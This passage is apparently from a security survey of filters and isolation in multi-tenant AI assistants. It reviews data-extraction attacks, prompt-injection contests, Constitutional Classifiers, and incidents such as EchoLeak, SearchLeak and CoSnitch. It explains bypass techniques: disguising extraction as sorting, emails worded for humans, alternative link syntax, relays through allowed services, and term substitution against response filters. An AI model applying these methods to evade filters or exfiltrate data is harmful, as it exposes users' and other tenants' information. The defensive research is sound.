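The original attacks did badly against the prompt filter because their commands openly asked for word-for-word copies. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the commands with ordinary tasks that require the model to repeat the documents, such as sorting them by relevance. They also tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard, which detects injections, and Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. This table gives the lowest and highest leakage among the six attacks on the financial documents, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model:

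| Filters | Original commands | Commands disguised as sorting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–58% | Not reported |
| Prompt filter | 0.2–2% | 11–52% |
| Prompt and response filters | Not reported in this test | 3–22% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.1–12% | 10–52% |
| Llama Guard | 7–57% | 11–59% |

Llama Guard made almost no difference even to the original attacks, since financial documents are not harmful content. The prompt filter and Prompt Guard stopped most of the openly worded attacks but few of the disguised ones. Adding the response filter to the prompt filter more than halved the leakage from every disguised attack.

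The response filter might have done better with a different measure of similarity. Both the filter and the scoring find the longest sequence of words that a document and a response share in the same order. The scoring divides its length by the length of the document, which gives the recall. The filter also divides it by the length of the response, which gives the precision, and combines the two as

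*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter blocks a response if *F* is above 0.5. Suppose a response copies five equally long documents in full, and the filter compares it with each document separately. The recall is 1 each time, but the precision is 0.2, because each document makes up a fifth of the response. *F* is then about 0.33, so the filter lets through a response that the scoring counts as five leaks. The vendor could fix this by using recall alone, but might then block more legitimate answers that quote a document at length. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often either filter blocked legitimate use.

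They did measure how another defence, a summariser that shortens retrieved documents before the model receives them, affected answer quality. With Google's Gemma 3 27B as the model and the scientific documents as the store, the summariser cut leakage from 20.2% to 0.9%. A language model judged that the documents supported 86% of the assistant's statements without the summariser and 41% with it.

In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) found summarising much less effective against their attack of the same name. ALDEN estimates which topics a store covers from the responses it receives, then sends questions about topics far from those it has already tried. They tested it on medical conversations, Enron emails and invented financial documents, with 250 questions for each. With GPT-4 as the assistant's model, ALDEN extracted 636, 711 and 702 distinct passages, while the best earlier attack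 on each store extracted 486, 609 and 520. Between 92% and 99.5% of ALDEN's questions revealed at least one personal detail, such as a phone number or email address.

Rewording the questions, reranking the search results and summarising the documents all had little effect on ALDEN. Adding random noise to the embeddings reduced the number of personal details that leaked, but enough noise to reduce leaks noticeably also made the search less useful. Lyu and colleagues did not test content filters. ALDEN ends its questions with an open command to reveal the retrieved text, much like the commands that the LeakDojo prompt filter caught, so a similar filter might stop the current version of ALDEN.

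### Extraction through ordinary questions

An attacker can also leave out the command and just ask questions. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called IKEA. The attacker needs to know only the general subject of a store, such as health. A language model suggests related concepts and writes a natural question about each one. If the assistant refuses or gives an irrelevant answer, IKEA avoids similar concepts from then on. If the answer is useful, IKEA moves to a concept that is close in meaning to the answer but as far as possible from the question, to reach documents it has not yet covered.

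Wang and colleagues tested IKEA and three earlier attacks with 256 questions each. Their prompt defense combined a detector of malicious intent, a keyword filter and an instruction to the model not to leak documents. Their response filter blocked answers that copied the documents too closely. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B with a store of 112,000 medical conversations. Each is the number of distinct documents extracted as a share of the most that the questions could have returned.

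| Attack | No filter | Prompt defences | Response filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 29% | 0% | 36% |
| DGEA | 41% | 0% | 4% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 19% | 0% | 8% |
| IKEA | 87% | 88% | 85% |

The filters had no clear effect on IKEA. In the store most like Birch's, which held 14,000 legal contracts, IKEA's rate was 58% without filters, 58% with the prompt defences and 57% with the response filter.

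IKEA's answers shared few word sequences with the original documents, so these rates do not mean that it copied 87% of their text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap score was 0.28 for the medical conversations and 0.13 for the contracts. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested how useful the stolen information was, by using IKEA's answers to build a copy of a small store about Pokémon, a subject the model knew little about without documents. With this copy, a model answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt defences had been active during the theft, and 41% when the response filter had been active. In another test, the original system answered 94% correctly. IKEA therefore obtained a good deal of real information through the filters, but much less than the whole store.

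Zhang and colleagues included IKEA among their six attacks, and their prompt filter cut its leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%. They and Wang and colleagues tested different versions of IKEA, so the two results do not contradict each other. Because LeakDojo counts only copied text, Zhang and colleagues added a command to copy the documents, and the filter could recognise that command.

Wang and colleagues tried harder to detect IKEA, their own attack. They trained one detector on sequences of questions from attackers and ordinary users, and adapted another from a firewall that looks for unusual shifts in meaning. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate use, the detectors caught 97 to 100% of two earlier attacks but only 3% and 0% of IKEA attacks. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 10%, they still caught only 24% and 11% of IKEA attacks.

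Wang and colleagues tested one defence that worked, but it harmed the assistant too much to be usable. Replacing a tenth of the documents in each search result with unrelated ones cut IKEA's extraction rate on the Pokémon store from 61% to 13%, but it also cut the assistant's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to zero.

### One private store or several tenants

None of these filter experiments had separate tenants. Only two of the studies below did, and they tested other kinds of protection:

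| Study | What the attacker tried to reach | Separate tenants | Protection tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and colleagues | Three secrets in a system prompt | No | Filters and instructions to the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four stores, one at a time | No | Prompt and response filters, summariser |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three stores, one at a time | No | Rewording, noise, re-ranking, summariser |
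| Wang and colleagues | Five stores, one at a time | No | Prompt and response filters, detectors |
| Arceo and Narsing | Other tenants' documents in a pooled index | Three | Permission rule in the search |
| *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) | Other tenants' confidential documents | Three | Isolated systems for each tenant |

In the last of these studies, one tenant was a human resources department with salary records. No prompt got the system to reveal another tenant's data. The test covered only attacks through prompts, and the study treats stolen database credentials and shared logs as separate risks.

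A private store with one group of users has a different problem from an index shared by Alder and Birch. Anyone allowed to use a medical assistant may ask it about a disease, and the harm comes when someone collects thousands of answers to build a rival product. Limiting the number of questions would help protect the private store, because the IKEA attack needs hundreds. It would help Birch much less, since a single answer can reveal Birch's price.

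The tenant setting could also make some leaks easier to recognise. A filter on a medical assistant has to distinguish a curious patient from a thief when both ask similar questions, while a filter for Alder could look for anything about Birch's business. It might catch a question that names Birch, but it could miss an employee asking what "our largest competitor" pays, or asking about the contract's subject without naming anyone.

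## Open contests and bounty programmes

Researchers who test a filter usually have a small team and a fixed number of queries. An open contest offers prizes to anyone who can break a system, and may attract hundreds of people for weeks. A bounty programme pays for one kind of finding, and may have no closing date. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, recommends contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* because fixed tests go out of date as attackers find new methods. Participants beat every challenge in the competition that Nasr and colleagues held.

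Contests measure only the attacks that people are willing to submit. Someone who can get past a commercial filter may keep the method secret, especially if a competitor's contract is worth more than the prize. Organisers also choose the targets and the rules, which can make a contest easier or harder than a real attack.

The supply of skilled participants is also limited. Matt Fredrikson, whose company runs some of the largest contests, told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models, because the work requires more technical skill than in 2024. Real attackers can also get help from AI. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models are better at writing injections, so a contest from 2025 may underestimate what an attacker could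 do with a newer model.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by Microsoft and its partners in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by filters. Each participant wrote an email to a fictional user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. The participant succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. In one scenario, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the user's inbox.

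The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. A second phase that spring brought the totals to 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. Participants knew which defence they faced. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a filter had flagged it and whether the assistant had sent the right message. They could not read the assistant's replies, but they could fail any number of times without penalty.

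There were four defences and a combination of all four. Two were Microsoft's Prompt Shields and spotlighting. The third, TaskTracker, looks for changes in a model's internal activity after the model reads retrieved text. Such changes may indicate that the model has started a different task. The fourth was a language model that judged whether an email contained an injection.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded, and the filters were a major reason. They flagged about 21,400 emails that made the assistant produce exactly the required message and missed only about 3,000. Disguising an attack also seems to have weakened it. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19% of the flagged submissions but only 4% of the unflagged ones, though some of the unflagged emails were probably not serious attacks.

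The table compares the defences in the first phase. The second column covers the profit-forecast scenario with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the assistant's model. The third covers all scenarios, but only for the teams that eventually succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues produced the last two columns by rerunning the filters after the contest on attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email and on 1,000 ordinary emails from Enron.

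| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average submissions before first success | Attacks detected | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not detect | Does not detect |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| Language model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% | 10% |

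The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks, but almost a third of the teams eventually got past it. Combining the defences helped considerably, although the combination flagged one in ten ordinary emails. Prompt Shields flagged no ordinary emails and was the easiest defence to get past.

For the second phase, the organisers updated the filters, removed special character sequences that imitate a model's formatting, and told the assistant not to follow instructions in emails. They also blocked attacks that had succeeded in the first phase and paraphrases of them. Nobody then beat the combined defences on GPT-4o mini, which is the contest's best result for filtering. Three teams beat them on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, in the simplest scenario.

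It is hard to tell how much security the improvements added, because the organisers made them all at once and the second phase was shorter, with fewer submissions. The attacks also became better at evading Prompt Shields, whose updated version detected 68% of the first phase's attacks but 49% of the second's.

The winner of the first phase of LLMail-Inject, who beat 36 of that phase's 40 levels, would have liked to read the assistant's replies because "an attacker would test on their own accounts first" (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). Alder could also test attacks on its own accounts.

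### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, Fredrikson's company, runs contests in which people attack AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario.

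Participants trying to obtain confidential information succeeded in 29.8% of sessions with indirect injections but only 7.8% with direct ones. The vendor serving Alder and Birch should therefore worry about Alder's uploads as well as its questions.

A second contest, in late 2025, added the requirement that the agent's final answer must not reveal the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. All the models failed at least once, but they differed greatly:

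| Model | Attempts | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

These differences depended more on who made the model and how than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model, scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

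Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked on others. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. An Alder employee who practised on a free model might therefore learn little about attacking a more resistant one.

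Neither contest tested filters. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off any filters that normally protected their models. Their results indicate what may happen once an attack has passed a filter. They probably overstate the danger in one respect, because participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take.

Gray Swan has repeated the second contest several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October it started a larger one, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan does not seem to have published the results of the larger contest by early December.

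### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for classifier filters comes from Anthropic, which uses them to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, generates artificial examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. Its main concern is universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most or all questions about a dangerous subject.

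Participants in the first bounty programme had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody won the $15,000 reward, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

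The filters did less well in a public demonstration with eight levels. A third-party page, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 interactions with the system. Four people passed every level, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first generation of classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%.

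*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer designs and further attacks on the first generation. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text. Others told Claude to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the response filter did not detect them. Glukhov and colleagues identified this weakness in filters that examine only the response. The newer designs therefore evaluate the response together with the prompt.

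Participants in these tests had eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the useful detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) |
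|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version avoids most of the extra computation by reusing calculations Claude has already made. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, reads the model's internal activity while Claude is writing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. This happened for about 5.5% of real traffic. If the first generation in this comparison increased computation by about 23.7%, as the original did, the production version increases it by less than 1%.

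Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, or five in every 10,000 questions. This includes any justified refusals, so the false positive rate cannot be higher. None of the filters in the previous two sections combined such a low refusal rate with so much resistance to deliberate attack.

It is less certain whether the production version resists attacks better than its predecessors. If it were only as strong as the first generation, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. This calculation unrealistically treats every query as equally likely to succeed, but it illustrates that a single successful attack is little evidence of improvement.

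A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty programme doesn't find one. Nobody in the programme found one for the design with a lightweight classifier followed by a stronger one, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) also reports an automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers after 660,000 queries, at a cost of $330. Anthropic still pays for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

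### From dangerous subjects to tenants' data

Stealing one record is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working on each of eight questions. It would work on all eight only 0.4% of the time, so it would rarely count as universal, but it would work on at least one 99.6% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many attacks worked on just one question, the figure that would matter most to Birch.

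A thief also needs much less from the model. Disguising a request often makes a model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when the questions were undisguised, but 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues disguised them in two ways that attackers had used. This loss of accuracy protects against someone who needs pages of accurate laboratory instructions. It would protect Birch's contract less, because the model only has to copy a price from a document in its prompt.

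Birch's prices are also harder for a classifier to recognise than text about making a nerve agent, because they look like Alder's prices. Text about nerve agents differs from most other text, so a classifier can learn to recognise it even in unfamiliar wording. If the vendor wrote a constitution that forbade revealing other customers' information, its training examples would go out of date with every new customer and document. A low refusal rate would also be harder to achieve, because Alder's employees ask about prices all day, while very few people ask Claude about nerve agents.

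The vendor may not be able to copy the production design either. The linear probe needs access to the model's internal activations, which a company that uses a model through an API usually does not have.

Some differences favour the vendor. It can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter, whereas LLMail-Inject let contestants fail any number of times. An attack that took 660,000 queries would stand out if it came from a company with a few hundred employees.

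No published contest appears to have targeted another tenant's data, but two came close. In the LLMail-Inject scenario with the profit forecast, an outsider used a planted email to steal a figure from someone else's inbox, much as Alder might use a planted document to obtain Birch's prices. 17% of teams beat the combined filters protecting that inbox.

The other case comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants played a patient talking to a medical assistant that could look up the records of 100 people, and they tried to obtain those of another patient. The assistant's instructions prohibited looking up or discussing other patients, but its lookup tool accepted any patient's number. There was no filter, and every model in the contest eventually disclosed another patient's records.

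## Incidents and measurements in deployed systems

Security researchers have bypassed the filters of widely used assistants, but in the best-documented cases the attacker was an outsider, rather than another tenant, trying to reach one organisation's data. When data leaked between customers, the cause was usually an ordinary programming error that didn't involve a filter.

### Outsiders who got past filters

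Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that anyone who could email an employee could make Copilot send out that company's data. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click anything. The attack, which Aim Security called EchoLeak, worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question that brought the email into the prompt.

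*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes three controls that the attack had to get past. The first was a classifier that looked for injections in incoming text. The email phrased its instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Many of the injections that beat filters in Nasr and colleagues' competition used a similar disguise. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, but not impossible, to detect.

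The next control was a response filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It caught the usual link notation but missed an alternative that browsers display the same way. An attacker could therefore use the email to tell Copilot to include an image whose web address contained the most sensitive information in the prompt. The browser would send out that information when it loaded the image.

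Microsoft had also limited which websites Copilot's page could load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was. That service would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Ravia's team also had to make sure that Copilot retrieved the email. They made it long, with sections on onboarding, leave of absence and other office subjects, and repeated the instructions in each. If a search system split the email into passages, the instructions would then appear in passages that matched many different questions. Another instruction kept Copilot from naming the email as a source.

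Of the three controls, only the classifier had to judge what a text meant. The other two followed fixed rules with gaps that engineers can close. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

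*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft has since begun to strip external content of embedded images and links in the alternative notation. Microsoft has also reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Reddy and Gujral recommend a firmer separation, in which an application never puts an outsider's email and internal documents in the same part of a prompt. They accept that this restriction might cause an assistant to ignore some relevant information.

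An ordinary access check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot fetched only documents that the employee was entitled to read. The leak happened because the same prompt also contained the outsider's text. Alder and Birch are easier to protect in this respect. Birch's employees need to read email from strangers, but they don't need Alder's documents, so the vendor can keep Alder's documents out of Birch's prompts.

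A year later, the security company Varonis found a different way to get data out of the same product, which it described in *SearchLeak* (2026). The employee clicks a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contains text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot treats that text as instructions. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image.

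Microsoft had a safeguard against such images that turned any formatting code in an answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already requested the image before the safeguard took effect. FINOS warns of the same weakness in filters that withdraw words after displaying them, but the consequence here was worse because nobody can withdraw data that has reached an attacker's server. As in EchoLeak, a permitted Microsoft service relayed the request, in this case Bing's image search.

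Microsoft published the advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 4 June. It rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 6.5, and reports no exploitation. The rating is higher than Microsoft's classification for AI systems would suggest, because that classification reserves "critical" for injections that need no action from the victim.

Microsoft has closed this path, but McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, argues that the root cause remains because models still cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. This criticism fits the model better than the response filter, which failed because it ran too late. If the filter had run before the browser displayed anything, this image would not have loaded, however the attacker worded the prompt.

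Microsoft patched a third flaw, in the consumer version of Copilot, on 18 August 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt as soon as the page opened. The prompt could make Copilot search services that the user had connected, such as Gmail, and then summarise a web page whose address contained the results. Copilot sent the data out when it requested that page. Separately, a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed even after the user changed their password.

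Varonis found the flaw partly by questioning Copilot. Copilot's response stated that links could not run prompts by themselves, but its explanation included an undocumented setting that made them do so.

CoSnitch is weak evidence about filters. Varonis encoded the stolen data, expecting this to help it avoid filters that search outgoing requests for passwords, but it does not describe testing the attack against such a filter. The case is better evidence about how long repairs take. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, so the patch took about eight months. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.8, and again reported no exploitation.

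### A bypass that exposes nobody's data

In January 2026, the news site BleepingComputer reported a dispute between Microsoft and a security engineer who had gotten Copilot to reveal its system prompt and had gotten a forbidden type of file past an upload check by encoding it as text. Microsoft declined to treat the findings as vulnerabilities because, it said, they crossed no security boundary.

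This follows from the criteria that Microsoft applies to Windows. A user who tricks a filter but obtains nothing belonging to anyone else has not violated a security boundary, even though the filter failed. EchoLeak and SearchLeak met the criteria because they exposed a victim's data.

The engineer's side is also reasonable, because attackers can combine flaws that look harmless. The alternative link notation in EchoLeak leaked nothing by itself, and Varonis writes that each of SearchLeak's three weaknesses might seem manageable alone. A company that waits for a complete attack before repairing anything may leave most of the flaws needed for that attack in place.

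The dispute matters in practice to a vendor that relies on a filter to separate tenants. Suppose the vendor buys the filter from a supplier with a policy like Microsoft's, and an Alder employee finds and reports a wording that the filter always misses. The supplier may call the miss an expected limitation and not fix it, even though in this application the wording reveals Birch's prices to Alder.

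### Data that crossed between customers

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in an open-source library its servers used to read cached data.

The servers sent requests to the cache over a pool of shared connections, and each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request on that connection, possibly for another user, then received it. Usually the answer was the wrong type and caused an error. When the type matched, the server accepted the answer as valid and displayed one user's data to another. A change OpenAI had made to its server that morning greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

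The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI took the service offline, worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug, and added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

A prompt or response filter would not have helped here, because the payment details never passed through the language model and a filter cannot tell from a conversation title which user it belongs to.

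Asana, which makes project management software, had a similar problem in a connector that let AI tools read its customers' data. The connector used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other programs. Asana released it on 1 May 2025 and found on 4 June that it could expose one organisation's project information to users from another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

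UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana took the connector offline the day it found the fault, and that there was no indication that anyone had exploited it or viewed another customer's data. Asana corrected its code and, according to SANS's *NewsBites*, reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. It offered customers logs to check for exposure and asked them to delete anything that was not theirs.

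The closest match to Alder and Birch is a case at the accounting software company Sage. A source told The Register, in an account repeated by Futurism, that a customer asked the company's assistant, Sage Copilot, for a list of recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts along with their own. The request was a normal use of the assistant and contained nothing for a filter trained on attacks to detect.

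Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. It called the problem minor and denied that sensitive information had leaked, saying that a very small number of customers had seen "unrelated business information". A company whose invoices were shown to another customer might consider them sensitive.

In 2026 researchers found four flaws in Dify, an open-source platform on which companies have built over a million AI applications. SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* (2026) reports that three of them could affect other tenants. One let any user of the platform's console preview any document. Another let an attacker use Dify's logging system to keep receiving copies of every message and response from an application, without having to manipulate the model. Dify fixed the flaws in version 1.14.2.

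Google's Dialogflow CX is a service for building customer support chatbots. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a flaw in the service let someone who had compromised one chatbot monitor its conversations and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same Google Cloud project. A project normally belongs to a single customer, so this was mostly a failure of isolation between one customer's applications rather than between customers.

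Rules about data can also fail inside a single organisation. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that in early 2026 a bug let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite their employers' policies against it. The software failed to apply sound policies, and no attacker was involved.

### Response times as a leak

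A shared cache of processed prompts can reveal one tenant's prompt to another tenant through response times. The server can reuse its earlier work only when two prompts begin with the same tokens, because the values it calculates for each token depend on that token and all those before it.

Suppose an answer normally starts after 600 milliseconds, but after 200 if the opening of the prompt is already in the cache. An attacker can then test a guess at another customer's prompt by timing one reply.

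An attacker who can confirm each part of a prompt before guessing the next needs far fewer guesses. With three unknown parts and 100 possibilities for each, the attack takes at most 300 guesses rather than up to a million. This is harder in practice because servers often cache the values in blocks of many fragments, so the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly before the timing changes. The attacker's own guess also enters the cache, so a repeat of it will be fast whether or not anyone else had sent it. That limits how often the attacker can repeat a measurement to average out random delays.

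In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such timing differences in commercial services. They used statistical tests to compare response times for prompts that should already be cached with those for new prompts. They detected caches shared by all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. They showed that response times carried information about other users' prompts, but they did not steal a real customer's prompt. Several providers changed their caching after the researchers notified them.

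An Alder employee would have a harder time than a customer who calls the model directly, because the vendor's orchestrator may add the system prompt, retrieved passages and earlier conversation before the employee's question. A guess is right only if that entire opening matches Birch's. The employee might still learn whether someone at Birch had recently asked a particular question, which could be useful if the question was about cancelling a contract.

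Giving each tenant a separate cache prevents this timing leak. The application attaches a different secret value to each tenant's prompts, and the server reuses earlier work only when the values match. An Alder prompt then runs at the same speed whether or not Birch has sent the same text. This requires more computation, because with 2,000 tenants the server may have to process the vendor's system prompt 2,000 times instead of once. The vendor could avoid most of the extra work by sharing only the cache for the system prompt, which is the same for every tenant and contains no tenant's data.

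### Two failures in a conventional database

Separations enforced in code have also failed, sometimes on a far larger scale. In 2021, Wiz found a way into other customers' databases in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service that thousands of organisations use. It found a different way in in 2025.

The first attack, ChaosDB, began in a notebook, an interactive document in which a customer can run code. Microsoft ran each customer's notebook in a container inside a virtual machine. According to Wiz's reconstruction, the researchers used a flaw to gain more privileges within the container and then changed its firewall rules, which only the container enforced. This let them reach the service's internal systems. The virtual machine had access to an administrator's certificate that many customers' machines shared, and one key encrypted different customers' access keys. The researchers could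 therefore retrieve and decrypt those access keys.

Microsoft disabled the notebook feature for all customers and notified those who might have been affected, according to Palo Alto Networks. This prevented further access through the feature, but someone might already have copied the keys. BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'* reports that Microsoft could not replace the keys itself and had to email customers advising them to do it.

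Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes the later attack. Cosmos DB translated queries in the Gremlin language into program code, which it ran under restrictions. The restrictions did not cover a feature that lets running code find and call other parts of a program. The researchers sent specially written queries to their own database and could then run any command on a gateway that served many customers.

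The gateway held a signing key that could obtain the access key for any account in any region. The researchers could also use it to reach a directory of accounts and look up a particular organisation's databases. The flaw exposed even databases that customers had cut off from the public internet, because the gateway enforced this restriction. It also exposed Microsoft's own databases, including some that store data for Copilot, which an attacker could have reached this way without passing through Copilot's filters.

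Wiz reported CosmosEscape on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point within two days. Removing the signing key required redesigning the service, and the new design did not reach all regions until July 2026. Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' tests. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) highlights how long it takes to remove such a secret from a running service and how little customers can do in the meantime.

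An advocate of filters could fairly cite these cases, because a failed filter exposes what one prompt contains or what the assistant can fetch for one user, while CosmosEscape could have given an attacker every database on the service. In both flaws, a customer's code ran close to a secret that gave access to other customers' accounts, and the repairs after 2021 did not prevent the same mistake elsewhere in the product.

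However, engineers could fix the defect completely, because once Microsoft had eliminated the signing key, no query could obtain it, however worded. Wiz concludes from the case that vendors should put at least one strong boundary around whatever a tenant controls and keep privileged credentials outside that boundary. Vendors can follow this rule and check whether they have.

### The gaps in the public record

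Nobody can calculate a filter's failure rate from these cases. If outsiders sent a million malicious emails to companies that use Copilot and the classifier stopped 99.99% of them, a hundred would get through. The public record might contain only EchoLeak, and that record would look the same if the classifier had stopped only half. The organisers of LLMail-Inject could count both the attacks their filters caught and those they missed, but companies rarely publish such figures for their own products.

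Companies' reassurances about exploitation are also limited by what they can detect in their logs. Varonis notes that the request that carried data out in CoSnitch looked like any other web request from Copilot. Guesses at a cached prompt look like ordinary questions. Sage learned of its fault because a customer reported it, but a less scrupulous customer could have read the invoices without telling the company.

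Researchers also choose their targets. Three of the Copilot flaws that Varonis reported in 2026 came from one team studying one family of products, so they are little evidence of whether Copilot is weaker than its competitors. Aim Security, Varonis and Wiz all sell security products, and successful attacks make better publicity than failed ones. Their descriptions of the flaws are still credible because Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws.

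| Case | Who could reach the data | Filter in the way | Main failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Outsider, by email | Yes, on input and output | Missed injection, gaps in link and image rules | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Outsider, after one click | Yes, on output | Safeguard ran too late | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| CoSnitch, 2026 | Outsider, after one click | No tested filter | Link ran a prompt automatically | Patch by Microsoft |
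| ChatGPT, 2023 | Other users, by accident | No | Mixed-up cache answers | Library fix, identity check |
| Asana, 2025 | Other customers, by accident | No | Fault in connector code | Code fix, connections reset |
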